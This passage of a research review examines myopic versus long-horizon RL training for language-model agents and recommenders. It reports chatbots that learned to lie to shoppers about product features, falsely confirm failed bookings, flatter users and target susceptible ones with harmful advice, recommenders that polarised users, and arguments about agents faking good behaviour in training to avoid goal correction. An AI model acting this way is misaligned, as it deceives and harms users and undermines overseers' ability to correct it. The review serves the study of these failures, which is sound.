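Customers were delighted with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they would have been better off without a chatbot. Their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement. In one example, the chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer the truth. Training with hindsight still worked fairly well when a much weaker model simulated the outcomes, which suggests that the simulator's independence from the conversation matters more than its accuracy.

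Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices gave the regret rate.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
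|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that the effect carries over from simulated customers to real ones, although all the training feedback came from a language model.

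There is also a theoretical argument for letting the judge see further. Suppose she compares two policies after seeing *N* further steps of their consequences, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues prove that her estimate of the difference is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this limit is 9 if she sees no further steps, about 3.1 if she sees ten and about 1.1 if she sees twenty. The proof assumes that her preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes them.

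### When hindsight helps and when it backfires

Farquhar and colleagues object that using hindsight to fix a single-step hack makes multi-step hacks possible again, as the frozen partner did in the loan task. They would rather keep approval as a forecast and address flattery in other ways, such as scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they can't easily check on their own.

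In the shop, as in the loan task, a frozen model reads what the agent wrote and makes a decision whose result feeds into the reward. The loan task's score was flawed, but a customer who finds out whether her television has 8K resolution learns something very close to what the designers care about. The safety of hindsight is therefore limited by how well the outcome is measured.

Some hacks remain possible even in the shop. People in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reveal that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Buyers found out whether their product was suitable, but not whether a cheaper one was too. If two suitable televisions cost $1,000 and $1,850, a customer steered to the more expensive one gets a utility of 0.54 and may be happy with it. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated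 customer saw everything, which would close these gaps, but real customers seldom find out about the products they didn't buy.

Hindsight is most useful when the harm soon shows up as a fact that the agent can't alter and that nobody could easily have checked at the time. The shop only partly fits, because a judge with the product table could have caught the lie about 8K resolution immediately, without simulation. This supports the view that other methods can deal with single-step hacks, although no such table exists for advice about a career or a marriage.

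Farquhar and colleagues have the better argument when the agent can affect how people measure the outcome, or when a bad outcome looks good. They worry mainly about much more capable systems and do not recommend MONA for current ones, so the two groups may disagree very little about today's shopping assistants.

### Finding the users who can be exploited

Real users differ in how easily a chatbot can influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all of them because of its earlier safety training.

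| Conversation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits such as gambling or drug use |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Lying that a failed booking had gone through |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | Playing down the risks so that the user would go ahead |

A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers trained the chatbot on every reply in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, as good examples, and in the lowest-rated sixteenth, as bad ones. The first reply in a two-turn conversation therefore got credit for the rating of the second, giving a horizon of two. The horizon was one in the other conversations, and the harmful behaviour also appeared there within a few rounds of training.

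The advice conversations show most clearly how a second turn can matter. For example, a user who is unsure about trying smoking may decide to do it between the two turns. In the simulation the experience is pleasant, which tends to raise the next rating, so the chatbot gains by pushing the user towards it. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. The four kinds of conversation differ in subject as well as length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the horizon.

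At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to target susceptible users when they made up half of the total and the description set them apart only by their favourite colour, red.

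Longer conversations made susceptible users easier to identify. When the opening message gave only faint clues, the chatbot had difficulty distinguishing them from other users in one turn but did so easily in two. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

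Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the study by Liang and colleagues, shoppers who bought nothing would have had no way to notice a trick like this.

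Williams and colleagues also ran exploratory experiments with horizons of up to ten turns, expecting manipulation to get worse. Training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence about the dangers of short horizons than of long ones.

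### Changing what people want

The evidence on longer horizons comes mostly from recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees next. Each recommendation is a step, and the reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement. A click is a cruder signal than a rating, but like a rating, it depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system can change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase their later engagement. They analyse it with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to define incentives. A path of arrows leads from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to their later clicks and the rewards for those clicks.

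The system can't observe those opinions directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who each click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system has the same record for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics. They argue that no practical redesign of the system's records would remove this hidden influence on its rewards.

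They then trained a recommender with Q-learning on simulated users who were reading political content. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more often. This is a multi-step hack, because the early recommendations increase its reward only through the later ones.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a fully myopic recommender with one that optimised for long-term engagement. The simulated users' preferences shifted in response to what the system showed them. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, so the system could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

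The researchers valued the users' choices by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The first value is ordinary engagement. The other two indicate whether people would have valued the same content if the system had not changed their preferences. In the last two rows of the table, the system's reward included all three values.

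| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, rewarded for all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded for all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

When only engagement was rewarded, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but users' choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic system had no incentive to change users' preferences to gain later clicks, but its recommendations still shifted them in the same direction, though much less.

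The last row complicates the case for a short horizon, because the long-horizon system protected people's initial preferences far better than the myopic one once the reward counted unwanted shifts as a loss. This partly follows from the setup, since both systems were trained to increase the total in the table and a long-horizon optimiser should increase it more. But the result shows that a longer horizon can reduce manipulation if the reward penalises it.

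This calculation requires a designer to know how people's preferences would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues could get this from their simulation. When they instead trained the long-horizon system on a model of the users learned from past behaviour, its total was still 15.52, compared with 3.36 when only engagement counted. Real people are much harder to model, and the researchers had deliberately built a simulation in which manipulation would be rewarded.

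### Three effects of a longer horizon

These results seem to conflict because a longer horizon makes some kinds of influence more attractive and others less. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains this by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent with a horizon of five can't learn to do it as a plan. A longer horizon also makes slow influence worthwhile. In one example, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him videos. He hates the first video, which earns a reward of −100, but he has changed by the second, and that video and each later one earn 100. Showing him the videos therefore earns a total of −100 at a horizon of one, 0 at two and 100 at three, while leaving him alone earns 0.

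The third effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent with a longer horizon can account for delayed harms that a myopic one ignores. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the system less. A myopic recommender always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the click. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

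The following example has all three effects. Suppose a recommender commits to one of three strategies. Useful recommendations earn 2 at every step. Clickbait earns 3 at the first step and 0.5 at each later step, because users are disappointed. Converting users to more extreme tastes earns −1.5 at the first step and 3 at each later step.

| Horizon | Useful | Clickbait | Conversion | Training favours |
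|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | Clickbait |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Useful |
| 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Useful |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10.5 | Conversion |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 25.5 | Conversion |

Horizons of two to four are safe here, much like the middle range in Camera Dropbox. But that range exists only because users see through clickbait quickly. If clickbait kept earning 3 for the first five steps, it would win at every horizon up to six and conversion would win from seven onwards, so no horizon would favour useful recommendations. A designer using an intermediate horizon therefore has to know both how soon quick tricks start to reduce reward and how long slow manipulation takes to increase it.

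Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly simple conditions, an agent with a long enough horizon maximises its total reward by manipulating a person's preferences, even if the manipulation is slow. The result holds if the agent can change the preferences irreversibly and the best average reward it can then get is higher than the best it could get without changing them. The reward it loses by making the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every step. The proof applies to a finite, predictable world in which the person has only two possible sets of preferences and each step's reward reflects the current set.

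### Which version of a person should judge?

Hindsight is also less reliable when the agent changes the judge's standards. The customer who wanted 8K resolution still wanted it after she had bought the wrong television, so her second rating exposed the lie. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly but is truly satisfied, so she would still approve if asked again later, because the assistant has changed her standards.

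If the person's final preferences decide the reward for every step, even a horizon of one doesn't help. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video then earns 100 instead of −100, because Bob is a conspiracy theorist by the time he judges it, so a system with a horizon of one would show it to him. This supports the warning by Farquhar and colleagues more directly than their loan experiment does, because the agent's influence on the judge is the whole source of the reward here.

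A designer could use the person's initial preferences instead, for example by freezing a reward model before training. The agent then can't raise its reward by making the person easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his preferences, the system will keep showing him the videos and will try to win him back if he changes his mind. Such a system may also push people towards a life they turn out to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his initial preference would keep encouraging him to become a poet.

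Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, including full myopia, and find faults in all of them. The most cautious rule allows the agent to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the agent had done nothing. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

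## Can an agent trained myopically still pursue long-range plans?

One-step training does not reward an agent for arranging its own later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may do so anyway. The training set-up can accidentally restore the incentive, and researchers have seen this in small simulations. The agent can also acquire long-range aims from its earlier training or from how it generalises. Language models already write as if they plan ahead, but the claim that myopic training could leave them with hidden long-range aims is supported mostly by argument.

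### Choosing between agents

Developers often train several versions of an agent and keep the best, and this choice can favour foresight even when training does not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the effect with an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
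|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent with a horizon of one step should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 a step, while an agent with a horizon of two should cooperate, earning 0 a step. Cooperation is the bad result in this test because it means a supposedly myopic agent is giving up reward now to get more later.

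Agents trained with REINFORCE at a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Even with the discount factor still at 0, the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

The reward table suggests why. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, because its previous move was cooperative, and −0.5 at every step after that. Agents that keep cooperating earn 0, so the defector soon ranks near the bottom and a copy of a cooperator may replace it.

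Krueger and colleagues also tried replacing the copying with a second optimiser, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over a number of recent steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when the total covered more than one step. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. The researchers suggest that it was also affected by a correlation between cooperation and current reward, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and so tends to have a good reward now.

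A similar effect appeared in a simulated news recommender that learned to predict users' clicks. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. Weaker recommenders apparently could not exploit their influence on users.

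Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits whichever agent arrives next, and gains no advantage over its rivals. This brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to its original level, although groups of ten agents compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work for the recommender, probably because the copies of the environment became different enough to need different recommendations.

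Ordinary engineering may have a weaker version of this effect. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a collection of arguments about how agents might become far-sighted, points out that engineers also adjust their training methods and keep what works. Suppose one-step training accidentally produces a hacking agent in one run out of twenty. If hacking earns the most reward, a developer who trains ten agents and keeps the one with the highest observed reward over whole episodes will choose a hacking agent about 40% of the time. She could reduce the risk by scoring single actions from a fixed set of situations, so that no agent benefits from situations it created.

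### Value estimates that include later rewards

Later rewards can also affect a myopic agent without any selection between agents. Krueger and colleagues trained agents on the same prisoner's dilemma with Q-learning, which in this case averaged the rewards that had followed each action. The discount factor was again 0, but in 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and some agents still did so after 50,000 steps.

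The agent could not see its previous move, so the average reward for each action mixed rewards received after cooperating with rewards received after defecting. Suppose the agent has been cooperating and then tries defecting. The first defection earns 0.5, which makes defecting look better, so the agent keeps defecting. Each further defection earns −0.5, and the average falls until cooperating looks better again. In the runs that failed the test, both averages stayed at about −0.07. An estimate that should have covered only the immediate reward had also included the delayed penalty for defecting.

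This result depended on an unusual starting point. Krueger and colleagues began each run as if the agent had just cooperated, and gave it one invented memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −0.5. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect. Letting the agent see its previous move would also avoid the problem, because it would compare the two actions in the same situation and find that defecting earned 0.5 more.

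A programming error could cause a more direct leak. Many RL algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the rewards still to come from each state. If a program cuts an episode short, it can add this prediction to make up for the rewards it did not see. The credit for the last action is then

r₀ + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the critic's prediction for the next state. Suppose a trainer cuts every episode into single steps but leaves this term in. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that earns nothing now but leads to a state worth 5 gets a credit of 4.5. The trainer believes the horizon is one, but the action gets credit for everything the critic foresees. MONA avoids this if the program treats each step as a complete episode, because there is then nothing left to predict. This leak follows from the formula, whereas the Q-learning leak comes from an experiment.

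### Weights shared between steps

A neural network uses the same weights to choose every action, so an update for one step can change behaviour at another. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) considers a network that answers a series of questions and can make a later question easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse.

Suppose the worse answer lowers the reward by 0.1 and the easier question later raises it by 0.5. Myopic training credits that gain to the parts of the network that exploited the easy question, not to the earlier answer. If a single part both gave the bad answer and exploited the easy question, it gains 0.4 overall, and the manipulation can survive. But if five other parts, which Demski compares to parasites, are equally good at exploiting the easy question, the six share the credit and get about 0.08 each. This is less than the 0.1 that the manipulating part lost, so training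 gradually weakens it.

Demski therefore thinks such manipulation would usually be fragile. But if the network develops a single planning mechanism, few other parts may represent its plans accurately enough to exploit them, and that mechanism could keep most of the credit. The same model acted at both steps in Farquhar and colleagues' language-model tasks, but the MONA agents did not learn the two-step hacks. Any leak through shared weights was too weak to produce a hack in those runs, though the tasks were short and did not test for a planning mechanism.

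Demski's term "partial agency" describes systems that pursue a goal through some kinds of influence and ignore others. A weather forecaster, for example, tries to make her forecasts match the weather without trying to change the weather to fit them. Such restraint seems unstable, because a system that used every kind of influence could do better. Demski tentatively suggests that learning encourages restraint by default, because it usually requires many similar episodes, and effects that cross from one episode to another get little or no credit.

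A reply under the post objected that a far-sighted agent can look myopic during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers, and that training might find such an agent more easily if it is simpler than a myopic one. Demski agreed that simplicity might matter in practice, but argued that agents that manipulate their training data should eventually lose out if training penalises them for it. This is a good answer for agents that give up reward to manipulate, but it does not cover an agent that behaves well throughout training and waits until afterwards to pursue its long-range plans.

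### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, whose argument Filan raised with Lindner, made a broader case in 2020 that myopic training brings no major safety benefit. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A one-step agent is useful for long tasks only if its supervisor approves of actions that serve long-term goals.
2. To judge this, she has to predict where each action will lead and decide how good the result would be.
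3. An agent can earn high approval by making similar predictions, so training encourages it to reason about long-term consequences.
4. Power helps with many long-term goals, so her approval will often favour gaining it. If she can recognise and penalise harmful ways of gaining power, she can do that in ordinary RL too.
5. Serious tampering is too difficult to happen by accident. The main task is to prevent the agent from forming the intention to tamper, and a short horizon gives little help with that.
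6. Myopic training therefore makes the supervisor's job harder without making the agent much safer.

Ngo supported this with a mathematical equivalence. Any approval score can be converted into a reward for ordinary RL that leads to the same best policy:

converted reward = approval of the action − γ × highest approval available in the next state

In the distracted reviewer example with one later step, the tedious log gets an approval of 0.6 and raises the next score from 0.7 to 1.0. Its converted reward is 0.6 − γ, and the next step adds γ, for a total of 0.6. Honest work gets 0.7 − 0.7γ now and 0.7γ from the next step, for a total of 0.7. Ordinary RL with the converted reward therefore favours honest work at every discount factor.

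The equivalence is correct, but it does not make ordinary RL safe when the trainer simply adds up the reviewer's scores. The conversion protects against tampering by subtracting the later approval that tampering would bring. Rohin Shah, later the senior author on *MONA*, asked why anyone would use the conversion, since approval already shows which actions deserve credit and the agent would have to work that out again.

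Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training would probably not produce an agent that thinks myopically. He still defended the approach, arguing that small errors in approval are unlikely to encourage a catastrophe, while small errors in an ordinary reward can. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

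Ngo replied that a person could also notice the circling while giving ordinary rewards. He added that an error in how the supervisor forms her approval can affect many actions at once. If she wrongly believes that some outcome would be wonderful, she will overrate every step towards it. Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, had argued that many partly independent judgements would all have to go wrong in ways that added up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the supervisor bases them all on the same expectations.

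Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they often do. For example, most people reject killing one person to give five others his organs, and Shah doubted that they work out the consequences first. Ngo thought this kind of judgement was useful when people already know what an agent should do, but not when an agent finds a new strategy whose merits nobody knows. Shah expected that supervisors could stay ahead of the agent with help from other AI systems. But he agreed that a supervisor less intelligent than the agent would probably have to focus on results.

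The *MONA* experiments answer part of Ngo's case, because shortening the horizon was enough to prevent the hacks. Those hacks also developed gradually under ordinary RL, so an agent could learn them without first intending to tamper. But the researchers had made the hacks easy to find, and Ngo was concerned with much harder forms of tampering. The researchers also did not examine whether the agents reasoned about long-term consequences.

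Ngo also amended his post to discuss outcome-dependent approval, which he called "semi-myopia". He accepted that semi-myopia would make useful agents easier to train but would leave more room for manipulation.

### Aims that the reward did not create

Farquhar and colleagues, citing Ngo, warn that a model's "character" might lead it to pursue hacks that its RL training does not encourage.

*Non-myopia stories* suggests that a language model might imitate someone with long-term goals. If a user asks how a particular entrepreneur would run a company, a good imitation has to include the entrepreneur's ambitions. A model trained on a short task might also go back to imitating a far-sighted character from its earlier training.

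An agent trained myopically might also learn long-term goals because they are simpler. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", and both earn the same reward during training. If training favours simple goals, the AI may learn the one without a deadline. One commenter objected that the training might not produce a goal at all, only habits that had led to stamps in the past.

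Far-sighted approval could have a similar effect. Suppose a programmer rates each new feature by how many users she thinks it will attract. An agent can earn high ratings by forecasting user growth itself and choosing features accordingly. It has then learned to plan for user growth well beyond the step in which it is rewarded. MONA is meant to teach such foresight, but the agent might still pursue user growth in situations where the programmer would disapprove.

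The most worrying possibility is that even one-step training could favour an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI might be rewarded for collecting stamps of every colour but want only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and earns less reward. If it cared about blue stamps in the distant future, it might collect every colour during training to stop its trainers changing its goal, and so earn more reward immediately. Correcting the goal would also increase the reward, so the argument depends on training producing a longer-term view more easily than the right goal.

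Myopic training can remove bad behaviour that lowers approval, as it did with the agent that had already learned to hack in Camera Dropbox. But it does not penalise a long-range aim that never lowers approval during training.

*Non-myopia stories* (2023) reported no known demonstration of unintended far-sightedness arising without an extra layer of selection, but a commenter then pointed out Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning result. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, still treats as open the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. It describes the concern as strongest for models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

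### Would a truly myopic agent be safe?

Even an agent that cared only about its present reward might not behave myopically. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) distinguished myopic training from myopic cognition, which concerns what the agent cares about. They hoped that myopic cognition would prevent deception, since an agent that hides its aims during training may be giving up reward now to gain something later. They acknowledged that nobody had a precise definition of myopic cognition.

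The main example is a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. Refusing to press it is like deception, because both sacrifice present reward for later reward.

Suppose, however, that the agent believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably did too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9 from pressing and 0 from refusing. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's will therefore refuse, even though it cares only about the present episode. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents cooperated because of a similar correlation, without reasoning this way.

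Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that does not know which step it is in should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell training from real use might behave deceptively in case it is in real use.

A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. If its only aim at each moment is to avoid pressing the button, it will refuse to press it without considering the future. Xu and Hubinger think such goals are unlikely in practice, but the example shows that myopia alone does not determine how an agent behaves.

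One proposal is to give agents a "dumb decision theory", a way of making choices that ignores correlations with copies of the agent and treats the agent's identity and place in time as certain. One commenter thought this would probably be about as difficult as aligning the agent. Myopic training offers some protection because it penalises an agent that gives up immediate reward to cooperate with its successors, but this penalty stops when training ends.

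### Goals beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers which goals could lead an AI to fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. It distinguishes goals that concern results within an episode from those that extend beyond it, where an episode is the period whose results training directly pressures the model to care about. Training cannot, for example, reward a model for what happens in the year five trillion, because that is too late to affect any update.

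There is also reason to doubt that myopic training will produce goals that extend beyond the episode. Training does not directly encourage these goals, and it penalises a model that gives up reward within the episode to pursue them. The exception is a model that seeks high reward during training because doing so helps it achieve its later aims.

Carlsmith concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop the beyond-episode goals that motivate scheming. Lengthening episodes is one way to train for long-term goals, but a month-long episode does not directly train a model to pursue outcomes over the following century. The risk is that a model that learns to pursue outcomes within the month may generalise to pursuing later ones.

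Carlsmith applies the same conclusion to short episodes designed to encourage long-term optimisation. MONA appears to fit this description, because rewarding work for its expected long-term value could encourage the agent to develop long-term goals. A myopic agent whose supervisor also considered only immediate effects would be less likely to develop such goals, but it would be much less useful.

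Good behaviour during training does not show what kind of goal a model has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of model that could all do very well in training. Fitness-seekers want influence over how the AI behaves once people use it, or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers want what that influence could bring them. "Kludges" have a mixture of other motives that happen to produce the right behaviour.

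A long-term goal could also appear after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that one copy of a model might develop such a goal by chance, while working on an unusually ambitious task, or after realising that it no longer makes sense to seek reward. The goal could then spread to other copies through stored memories or shared context, so it might need to arise only once. This mechanism has been proposed but not observed.

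A short-sighted agent could serve someone else's long-term plan. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a person who offers the stamp collector stamps today if it can guarantee a payment tomorrow. The agent cares only about today's stamps, but it has to arrange tomorrow's payment to get them.

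## Is a short horizon worth its cost for today's language-model agents?

Language-model agents now work on tasks with dozens of steps, and a trainer has to decide how much of the task each action gets credit for. Several recent experiments found that long tasks make training unstable, which is a possible reason to use short horizons. However, most of the methods that solved this problem kept the long horizon and added rewards during the task, so their results are little evidence of what an agent would lose under one-step training with approval.

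### Why long tasks are hard to learn

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, an ICML 2026 study, compared tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning but differed only in how many actions a solution took. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Longer tasks require more correct actions, so the agent succeeds less often and has fewer successes to learn from. It is also harder to work out which action caused a failure.

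Combining several moves into one action and splitting the goal into subgoals both helped on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on these shorter problems could often solve longer ones without further training. Both changes reduce the number of decisions between an action and its reward. Unlike myopic training, neither requires the trainer to withhold credit for later rewards.

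Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They trained small Qwen models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object. Under GRPO, every action in an attempt gets the same credit, based only on whether the attempt succeeded. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but failed overall, so they earned the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others.

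Their method, BEACON, also rewards milestones. It multiplies an action's milestone credit by 0.95 for each step between the action and the milestone, so an action ten steps earlier gets about 60% of the full credit. It compares this credit only among attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds it to the credit for the final result. The table shows success rates by the number of actions a perfect agent would need.

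| Model and training | Up to 4 actions | 5 to 7 actions | More than 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 84.1% | 79.7% | 64.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, BEACON | 95.1% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

Long tasks are harder even without training on long-range credit. GPT-4o, which had no training on these chores, fell from 71.4% to 49.8%. The fall from 76.7% to 53.5% therefore doesn't measure the harm done by long-range credit. The improvement from GRPO to BEACON on the same long tasks is better evidence that long-range credit was the problem. But BEACON still credits every action with the final result, so its horizon is the full episode. Its milestones are also real changes in the simulated house, so an agent can't reach them by impressing a judge.

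Other work describes the same difficulty. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that identical actions can lead to very different final results, and that the variance in results can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that its method could learn from about 95% of attempts, compared with about 0.2% when only the final outcome earned a reward.

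A trainer can also keep the single final reward and build up to long tasks gradually. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chained school maths problems together so that each answer fed into the next. Training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains. Starting with single problems and lengthening the chains in stages raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.57% to 9.82%. The model worked through each chain in one reply, so the horizon stayed at a single turn while the task got longer.

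### Crediting whole conversations

In dialogue, the case for a longer horizon is that people often can't judge a reply until they see how the conversation continues. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but this depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. They therefore collected preferences between whole conversations and gave every turn credit for the result.

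In the main test, a model had to teach a topic to a simulated student, and a language model judged the lessons. The multi-turn methods clearly beat methods that treated each turn separately. In a second test, an agent played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. The agent learned as well from comparisons between conversations as from the prices. Good performance in this second test is not evidence of safety, because the dealer's job is to influence the customer.

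*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) puts the foresight into the reward instead. For each reply, a program simulates several ways the conversation might continue over the next few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's reward is the average score of these conversations. The score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

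On simulated tasks, a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 16.5% of difficult maths problems correctly, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, users were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model and finished about 10% faster. The time saved is more persuasive than the satisfaction ratings, because people can also be satisfied with an assistant that misleads them, as the shoppers in the hindsight study were at first.

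The experiment most relevant to foresight varied how many further turns the program simulated, from none to three. Simulating more turns generally improved document writing, and two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation. In one coding example, the user wanted a function to split a text file into words. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred a reply that guessed what the user wanted and wrote the code, but a reply that asked first scored much higher when rated on the simulated conversations.

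CollabLLM trains each reply only on that reply's score, so it formally has a horizon of one turn. But the score depends on a simulated continuation of the conversation in which the agent takes part, so it is outcome-dependent approval. A reply could raise its score by making the simulated user more engaged later, whether or not this helped with the task.

These results show that foresight is valuable in conversation, but they don't show that the reward for it has to be based on outcomes. An experienced judge might know that a clarifying question usually saves trouble, and could reward it without any simulation. None of the rewards that Wu and colleagues compared was based on such a forecast by a judge, so we don't know how much of the improvement MONA would have kept.

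### When one-step credit is enough

Some tasks with many turns need no foresight. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that writes a program, receives the results of some tests and tries again, for up to three turns. A second model, the verifier, learns to score programs. For each problem, the trainer finds the model's best-scoring program and teaches the model to write it at every turn. No turn gets credit for what happens in later turns.

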